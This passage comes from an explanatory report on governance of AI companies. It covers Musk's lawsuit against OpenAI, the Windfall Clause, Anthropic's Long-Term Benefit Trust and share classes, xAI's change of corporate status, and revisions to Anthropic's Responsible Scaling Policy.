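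An employee or regulator who wants to know how OpenAI would treat a rival close to AGI can now consult two documents, but will find an answer only in the older one. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that it still stands by the stop-and-assist clause, and to describe how it has prepared to use the clause.

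## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and who may enforce a charity's promise

The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, went to court instead. His case, *Musk v. Altman*, tested whether a private donor can hold a charity to its founding promise. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

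### What Musk had to prove

Musk dropped an earlier suit in state court, then sued in federal court in Oakland in August 2024. He and his AI company, xAI, began with 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them, and Musk abandoned others. When the jury deliberated, the two remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

Under California law, a charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a person (the settlor) who shows an intention to create the trust. Nobody has to sign a document headed "trust". A gift for a charity's general purposes is not enough, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as a donation to a hospital for medical research, can create a trust. Musk therefore had to prove that his gifts had a specific purpose and that OpenAI had departed from it.

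To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that OpenAI had received a benefit at his expense and that letting OpenAI keep it would be unjust. Courts use this claim to order repayment where the parties never made a contract.

### A donor's right to sue

Musk first asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused and declined to join his suit, so Musk needed standing of his own.

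California courts have gradually allowed more such plaintiffs to sue. In *Holt* (1964), the state's supreme court held that trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" could sue alongside the attorney general, who cannot watch every charity. In 2005 an appeals court let a foundation sue UCLA over a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery the foundation had endowed. The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law, also changed. Its 1959 edition excluded settlors (the people who create trusts) from suing, but the 2012 volume of its successor lists them among those who can.

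OpenAI (2025) argued in a motion that October that no California court had adopted the 2012 change and that Musk was not legally a donor to OpenAI. Some of his money had gone through YC.org, which sponsored OpenAI before it had its own tax exemption. The rest had gone through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money.

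The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Musk had kept the right to advise the funds where to send his money, and they had sent it to OpenAI. She reasoned that barring every donor who used an intermediary from suing would leave many charitable trusts with less protection.

Her ruling helps donors, but it does not bind other courts. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls donor standing an unanswered question, which is correct as a matter of precedent. An appeal could leave donors worse off, because OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing again that Musk never had standing, and the appeals court could agree.

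### What the founders promised

Musk said he gave to OpenAI on the conditions that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit. No contract recorded either condition. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why he had put in tens of millions of dollars without one, and his lawyer answered that his relationship with Sam Altman had been "built on trust". The judge replied that this was "a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025).

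The $38 million included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent that continued until September 2020. It made up more than a quarter of the $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020.

Musk relied on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the founders' early emails and an exchange in September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more capital. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman sent word that he would also like to continue with it. But in private notes that November, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they converted three months later, "then it was a lie."

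OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The company called Altman's and Brockman's words expressions of feeling, and its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the money came without conditions. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, which would supply it with cash.

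The documents mostly support OpenAI. The 2015 certificate qualified its promise of open-source technology and did not bar the nonprofit from owning a business. The nonprofit still exists. The September 2017 emails came after Musk had given most of the money, so they could hardly have set the terms of those gifts.

OpenAI's reply is weaker on what the founders understood at the time. Brockman's worry about lying suggests that he expected Musk to take the assurances as a commitment. In 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and could not imagine that they had meant to fund a closed, for-profit venture. The judge thought the evidence conflicted enough to need a trial.

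### The refusal to block the restructuring

In December 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until the case was over. The judge refused in March 2025. She wrote, as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, that whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up", so Musk had not shown that he was likely to win.

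If there was a trust, though, she thought the balance of fairness "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". She noted that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* took this as a sign that the core claim could have merit if the right plaintiff brought it. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, was more cautious in Stanford Law School's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), saying that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in the plan, but that the court needed more evidence. His reading fits the order better, because everything the judge said in Musk's favor depended on a trust that Musk had not yet proved.

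The judge offered to hold an early trial in the fall of 2025, citing the public interest in preventing an unlawful conversion. The trial did not begin until the following April, six months after OpenAI had completed its restructuring. By then, a victory for Musk would have meant unwinding a company whose new shares investors and employees already held, and it is much harder to persuade a judge to do that than to order a delay.

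### The verdict and the appeal

The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026). Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. The jury was only advisory, so the judge had the final decision.

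On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims had been filed too late. Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits* reports that they ticked "yes" when asked whether the time limit barred the trust claim, and again for unjust enrichment. The form's instructions were then to skip the remaining questions. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed too. The judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict, accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

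The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had violated one, or whether anybody had profited unjustly. Both sides have claimed more than the court decided. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

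Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were still preparing the appeal on May 26. Its progress since then is unclear. The antitrust claims that the judge had set aside for a later phase were still pending. A losing party must normally wait for the whole case to end before appealing, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the claims already decided.

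Musk's appeal will be difficult because the date when he should have known of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. The law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that the advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the judge's own findings will matter most.

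### How gradual change can outlast the time limit

A plaintiff in California has three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and, on the theory Musk used, two years for unjust enrichment. Each period starts when the plaintiff discovers the breach or learns enough that a reasonable person would investigate. Counted back from the day Musk sued, the cut-off dates are August 5, 2021, for the trust claim and August 5, 2022, for unjust enrichment, according to The American Bazaar.

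Musk argued that OpenAI had changed by degrees, and that he discovered the full extent only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal, announced in January 2023. The court record shows how much had happened by then:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Altman and Brockman expressed support for the nonprofit structure | By his later testimony, he already suspected that they were tricking him |
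| August 2018 | Altman drafted terms for a for-profit subsidiary | Altman sent him the draft, and he did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the subsidiary, then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there | He asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it; no evidence shows that Altman told him about the transfer |
| April 2020 | OpenAI amended its certificate, replacing "seek to open source" with "seek to distribute" | He was still paying the rent |
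| September 2020 | Reports appeared that OpenAI had licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft | He wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and made his last payment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion | He said this revealed the true extent of the change |
| August 2024 | | He sued |

A donor has no obviously right time to sue. In March 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, that investors' profits were capped and that nobody had suffered harm. By 2024, it could answer that the donor had known for years. Musk contended that the cap was "illusory" from the start, since investors could collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. Under the 2023 deal, Microsoft's limit began at $60 billion and was to grow by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it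 in under four years. A donor who knew only that a cap existed could not have judged whether it was a real limit.

Musk is a poor example of a donor deceived by a series of small steps. He had sat on the board, received the 2018 draft, and complained in public in September 2020, almost a year before the cut-off for the trust claim. The verdict form does not show which event the jurors thought had started the limitations period, but many people would have considered that complaint enough. An ordinary donor with less access might have had a better case for late discovery.

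OpenAI could argue both that it never promised to remain a nonprofit and that Musk sued too late. The jury accepted the timing defense and made no finding on whether there was a promise. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether the time limit protected OpenAI from liability for a gradual breach, or whether none of these steps broke a promise to Musk.

An attorney general has much longer to act than Musk did. California's Government Code gives the state ten years to sue over a charity's assets, so it could sue over the March 2019 subsidiary until 2029. The state is unlikely to do so after negotiating the 2025 conditions, but Musk's deadline would not have applied to it in 2024. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk is unusual because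 he owns a rival company, but few donors without one would have paid for such a lawsuit.

### Rights written in advance: the Windfall Clause

Musk struggled largely because he had to prove, years later, what his gifts had been meant for. The foundation that sued UCLA had avoided much of this trouble by writing down its conditions and naming where the money would go if UCLA failed to meet them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, proposed that AI companies sign a binding agreement to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large.

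The obligation would rise in brackets, like an income tax, with each bracket set as a share of world economic output. In the report's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and a company made $2 trillion in profit, it would owe $9 billion on the profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion.

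The proposal depends on companies signing early. While such profits remain unlikely for any one company, the promise costs little and may earn goodwill. O'Keefe and co-authors argued that American corporate law would let directors sign, because courts give them broad discretion over charitable giving.

The other party to the contract could sue over a missed payment without an attorney general's permission. Each missed payment would also have a date, which would avoid most of the argument about when the limitations period began.

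The design also has gaps. The company and the other party could agree to weaken the contract, so the choice of that party matters a great deal. A company might also try to book its profits in an affiliate that had not signed. The clause covers only money, so it would not have kept OpenAI open source or under a nonprofit's control. No AI company is known to have signed such a contract.

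## Public benefit charters: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and xAI's change of status

Musk spent nearly two years in federal court trying to prove what OpenAI had promised its donors. Anthropic's promise is easier to find because it has been in the company's certificate of incorporation since 2021. Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, to elect directors who would take the promise seriously. The promise's wording has barely changed, but the rules on who elects the directors and who can overrule the trust have changed several times, most recently in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Musk's own AI company, xAI, was also a public benefit corporation (PBC), but reportedly gave up that status in 2024 without announcing it.

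### The benefit clause

Anthropic's 2021 certificate commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in copies from the State of Delaware. Later certificates state the aim as "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares, gives the same purpose.

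The newer wording helps a cautious board a little, because a director who wants to hold back a profitable model over a danger that may be ten years away can point to the words "long term". But neither version defines responsible development or mentions testing or withholding models. A clause this general can last for decades because the company is unlikely ever to find it inconvenient.

Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. There is little precedent because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller.

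The clause might matter most in a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. The price was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC, unlike Twitter's, could weigh the public's interest against the price, and under Delaware's lenient standard a court would probably accept their decision.

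Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not give them a reason to do it. Anthropic writes that PBC status gives its board "legal latitude", but that the company did not think this was enough for the problems it expected from much more powerful AI. It therefore gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose directors.

### How the trust elects directors

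The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary stockholder matters but lets its holder elect and remove a set number of directors. Under the original timetable, Morley and colleagues write, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The certificate set the last step for May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising date came first. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's mid-2024 reading of the document, the trust would be able to elect two directors from July 2024 and three from that November.

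The trust used its power slowly. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. The trust could have elected a majority of the board from November 2024. As the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston has noted, it did not have that majority until April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, of which the trust could fill four. The delay does not seem to have violated the certificate, which gave the trust a right to elect directors rather than a duty to do so by a certain date.

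The majority lasted only weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kreps resigned in May and that his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three elected by stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). If they tied, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had an extra vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote management on their own while the seat was empty.

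An earlier clause had limited their power less obviously, without changing the provisions about the trust itself. Sometime between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic added a rule to its certificate that certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, could require the consent of either the director chosen by the preferred stockholders or 61% of all directors. Three of five directors is only 60%, so the trust could have elected a majority of the board and still been one vote short on those decisions. The September 2026 certificate no longer contains the rule, but loops thinks the investors' agreement probably still gives that director some powers.

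The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the registration statement denies the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, but they also advise it, including on changes to its safety policy.

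In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' backgrounds support that conclusion. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees, but he left in April 2024. Trustees can choose good directors without being AI researchers, but a research background would help them judge whether those directors were asking management the right questions.

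### The earlier rules for overriding the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Its lawyers called this a "failsafe". Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajorities had to be. AI Lab Watch found some of the thresholds in the certificate, which required a board vote and either of two stockholder votes to amend the provisions on Class T stock. The thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its right to a board majority.

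| Vote needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Either: separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
| Or: one vote by all voting stock except Class T | 75% | 85% |
| And in either case: the board | 75% of directors | 75% of directors |

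Series A is the preferred stock that Anthropic sold in its first large funding round. The board vote was the strongest protection once the trust had filled its board seats. On a five-member board, 75% means four votes, so at least two of the trust's three directors had to agree. On a seven-member board, it means six votes, including at least three of the trust's four. This protection was much weaker if the trust left its seats empty.

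Critics worried mainly about investors. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, a power the article calls a "kill switch". Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If they had held voting stock, a few large companies together might have held close to 85% of it. An activist investor might also have bought up shares, removed the trust, installed managers who would put profit first, and sold at a higher price.

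Amazon and Google turned out to hold no voting shares, which answers much of this criticism. The activist's plan also looks hard to carry out. The route through separate votes needed three-quarters of the founders' stock, the other route needed 85% of all votes, and both required the support of most of the board.

These thresholds may not be the failsafe at all. AI Lab Watch found one clause that apparently barred Anthropic from taking power away from the holder of Class T stock while that stock existed, and another that kept the stock in existence until the trust agreed to convert it. The site's author called this reading "crazy" and suspected a mistake. Two years later, loops read the September 2026 certificate the same way and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes.

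If both readers are right, the power to remove the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, a private contract. Anyone can buy a copy of the certificate from Delaware, but Anthropic had not published the agreement, the more important document, by October 2026. Morley and colleagues describe one other power in the agreement, which lets the company and some long-term stockholders enforce the trust. Such a right would normally matter only if the trustees broke the trust's own rules. But without the agreement, outsiders cannot check whether that is true here or how many votes are needed to end the trust.

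### Five classes of stock

In 2026 Anthropic prepared to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, it asked shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would give the seven co-founders control of most corporate votes. The structure in the October registration statement has five classes of common stock:

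| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Special power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% | Can decide elections for the directors the trust does not choose | No |
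| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | None | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept this structure a week later. Drawing on the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three. One of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

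Selling new stock cannot dilute the Class F share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, and that a founder who gave away even 98% would keep a say in how the 50.1% is voted. The filing warns Class A stockholders that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

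However, if a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote. Suppose the founders are split and Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal. The Class F votes then also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. Public investors would therefore have real influence when the founders are split, which is also when the company would be least stable.

The Class F share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors that ordinary stockholders elect. Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust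 to run it afterwards.

Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on that committee. The committee receives advance notice of the trustees' choice of new trustees, which gives management a chance to object before the trust fills a seat, but not a veto.

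### Counting the votes before and after the listing

Changing the benefit clause requires a different vote from changing the trust's rights. In this invented example, set before the listing, there are 1,000 votes. The founders have 200, holders of Series A stock have 100, holders of other voting preferred stock have 500, and employees and other common stockholders have 200.

Under the rules from November 2025, amending the trust's provisions by separate group votes would take 150 votes from the founders, 50 from Series A and 375 from the other preferred stock, or 575 in total. The alternative is 850 votes from any holders. In this example, the founders can block both routes by voting together, because the first requires 150 of their votes and the other holders have only 800 votes, too few for the second. If the founders held 150 votes or fewer, the other holders could reach 850 without them.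 Both routes would also require approval from at least six directors on a full board of seven.

The public benefit clause had less protection than the trust meant to protect it. As AI Lab Watch describes the certificate, the special thresholds covered the Class T provisions and the amendment rule itself, but not the article containing the public benefit. Under Delaware's default rule, 501 of the 1,000 votes and an ordinary board majority would have been enough to delete the clause, unless investors had negotiated a separate veto.

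After the listing, the Class F share has 501 votes and all the Class A shares together have 499. If the default rule still applies to the benefit clause, four of the seven founders, a majority, can decide the stockholder vote on amending it. The board must still propose the amendment, which takes four votes on a full board. Stockholders elect only three directors, so at least one director chosen by the trust has to agree.

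| Change | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the benefit clause, under Delaware's default rule | 4 of 7 directors and any 501 votes | 4 of 7 directors and the founders' one share |
| Change the trust's right to elect directors | 6 of 7 directors, and either 575 votes from the right groups or any 850, possibly with the trust's own consent | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing |

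The need for a trust-elected director's support is a check, but a vacancy can remove it. In October 2026, the board had three trust-elected directors and three others, so Dario Amodei's extra vote could have passed a proposal that every trust-elected director opposed, provided he had no conflict of interest.

The second row of the table describes a larger change. Before the listing, investors had a part in any vote to amend the trust's provisions. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the trust "with the employees", whose Class E shares exist for a limited set of such votes. On this reading, outside investors would no longer be the main threat to the trust. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, before the underwriters bought extra shares, all in Class N stock. If they sold to unaffiliated buyers, the stock would generally convert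 to Class A, but this would only divide the same 49.9% of the vote among more holders.

It is unclear whether employees would restrain the founders. Many joined because of the company's mission, and they may know more than outsiders about how it treats safety. But they also work for the founders and own stock whose value depends on growth. At OpenAI in November 2023, employees sided with their chief executive against a board that was trying to use its powers. If Anthropic's trust ever dismissed a popular founder through its directors, an employee vote could easily favor the founder.

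Public investors gained very little control over these arrangements. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that buyers had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Even voting together, those buyers could not outvote the Class F share in a general vote.

The listing did greatly reduce the stake needed to sue over how the PBC's directors balance their duties. Before the listing, shareholders needed 2% of the company, worth $19.3 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. They now need $2 million of stock, the threshold for listed companies, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A modest investment fund could bring such a claim, though Delaware's lenient standard for directors would still make it hard to win.

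### What a prospectus does to a safety promise

A false statement in a registration statement can cost a company money, whereas breaking a promise on its website usually leads to embarrassment. Under the federal Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they can show that they checked the document with proper care. A statutory protection for companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

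Suppose a prospectus states, "We delay every model that fails our safety tests," but the company has been releasing models that failed. When the public finds out, the share price falls from $83 to $60. Somebody who bought 100 shares in the offering could claim up to $2,300. A person who was harmed by one of the models but owned no shares would have no claim under this law. The law requires the company to be accurate in what it tells investors, but does not require it to delay models that fail its tests in the future.

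Lawyers therefore surround a promise with qualifications, many of them in the "risk factors", the part of the document that warns investors what could go wrong. Investors will find it harder to complain about something the company warned them it might do. A warning that the company may give up revenue for the sake of safety can help the promise, while a warning that it may change its safety policies can weaken it.

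Lichtenberg quotes the warning in Anthropic's filing about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, so that it sounds as much like a normal company as possible. In an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees had urged governments to prepare for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz summarizes Anthropic's position on slowing down as "not something they will do on their own". He writes that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants the rest to apply to the whole industry.

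That position is consistent with a belief that one company's pause would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. It also limits what anyone can expect from the words "responsible development" in the certificate. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The filing does not forbid Anthropic from slowing down alone, but doing so would surprise investors who bought shares on that description, and directors would have to explain why the public benefit justified the cost. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to ask investors for patience in its first years on the market while it burns through billions of dollars, which would probably make that explanation harder.

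The duty to inform investors can also lead a company to disclose facts that a safety policy alone might not bring out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic, in its amended filing of November 2, added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic can revise its framework, but while the definition remains, investors have a legal reason to care whether the company has met it.

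A prospectus does little to preserve a promise after the sale. Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured its motto "Don't Be Evil", ABC News recalls, but the motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it. Anthropic is more cautious in its filing about the future of its own structure. It explains what would happen if the Class T stock ceased to exist, and says the purpose of such provisions is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that even if somebody with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. However, the new holder could choose most of the people who interpret those provisions.

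### xAI's change of status

xAI reportedly gave up its PBC status in 2024, the year in which Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. It made no announcement, so this was a quiet revision of an unusually important kind. Removing a benefit clause ends the directors' legal duty to weigh the public benefit, whereas deleting a page from a website ends no duty at all.

It is not clear who voted for the change at xAI. In a private company, a small group with no reason to publicize an amendment may approve it, and the filed amendment stays in a state office until somebody asks for a copy. Formal amendment rules therefore did not ensure that the public would hear about the change.

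xAI's loss of PBC status may have mattered later. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026, and its value rose to $1.25 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A benefit clause matters most in a sale or merger, as Gadinis's Twitter example shows. Unless xAI had become a PBC again, its directors had no PBC duty to weigh the public's interests when considering the merger.

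At Anthropic, a similar change would normally need the support of the founders and at least one trust-elected director. As a listed company, it would also have to describe the proposal to its stockholders in a public document before the vote.

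## Safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Anthropic's promises about testing models and holding them back are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, rather than in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI adopted its own, the Preparedness Framework, within months. Ten more companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

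These frameworks are much more specific about dangerous models than any certificate, but much easier to rewrite. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. In February 2026 it removed the policy's best-known promise, which was to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough.

### How Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version, includes the rules for amending it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

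Anthropic's board must consult the trustees before changing the policy, but it doesn't need their consent. If management proposed deleting a promise and every trustee objected, the board could hear their objections, approve the deletion by four votes to three, and publish the new policy that afternoon without breaking Anthropic's rule. The trust's main protection is the votes of the directors it elects. The trustees could also replace those directors afterwards, but the promise would already have been deleted.

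The trust can veto one kind of decision. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models create much the same danger anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report in which it makes that argument. But the veto is only a clause in the policy, so the board could delete it after consulting the trustees.

No outsider takes part in this, and the rule sets no waiting period. Anthropic calls the policy "voluntary" and covers its legal duties in separate compliance documents.

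### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL) and promised to pause if it could not put the next level in place in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

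Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund write that under version 1.0, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the exception to a much more ordinary situation. If a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, although it would also press the US government to regulate.

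In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic called version 2.0 "a significantly updated version" of the policy. But the change log lists eleven changes and leaves out the wider exception. It also describes the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic presented the log as covering only the most notable changes, and anyone who compared the two policies could have found the new wording in a footnote. Still, a reader who relied on the log would have thought the promise was as strong as before.

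### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to test its models at least every three months. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing well. The company also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy required, and it dropped that requirement.

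A delay of three days probably endangered nobody, and six months may be a better interval. But Anthropic broke the promise as well as revising it, and the public knows about the breach only because the company reported it. An outsider comparing the two versions would have seen only that the interval had become longer.

In version 2.1 of its policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. The order matters because a company that writes a test after building the model can choose one that the model will pass. Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It acknowledged dropping the old promise in the change log but mentioned only the new one in the notice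 on its updates page.

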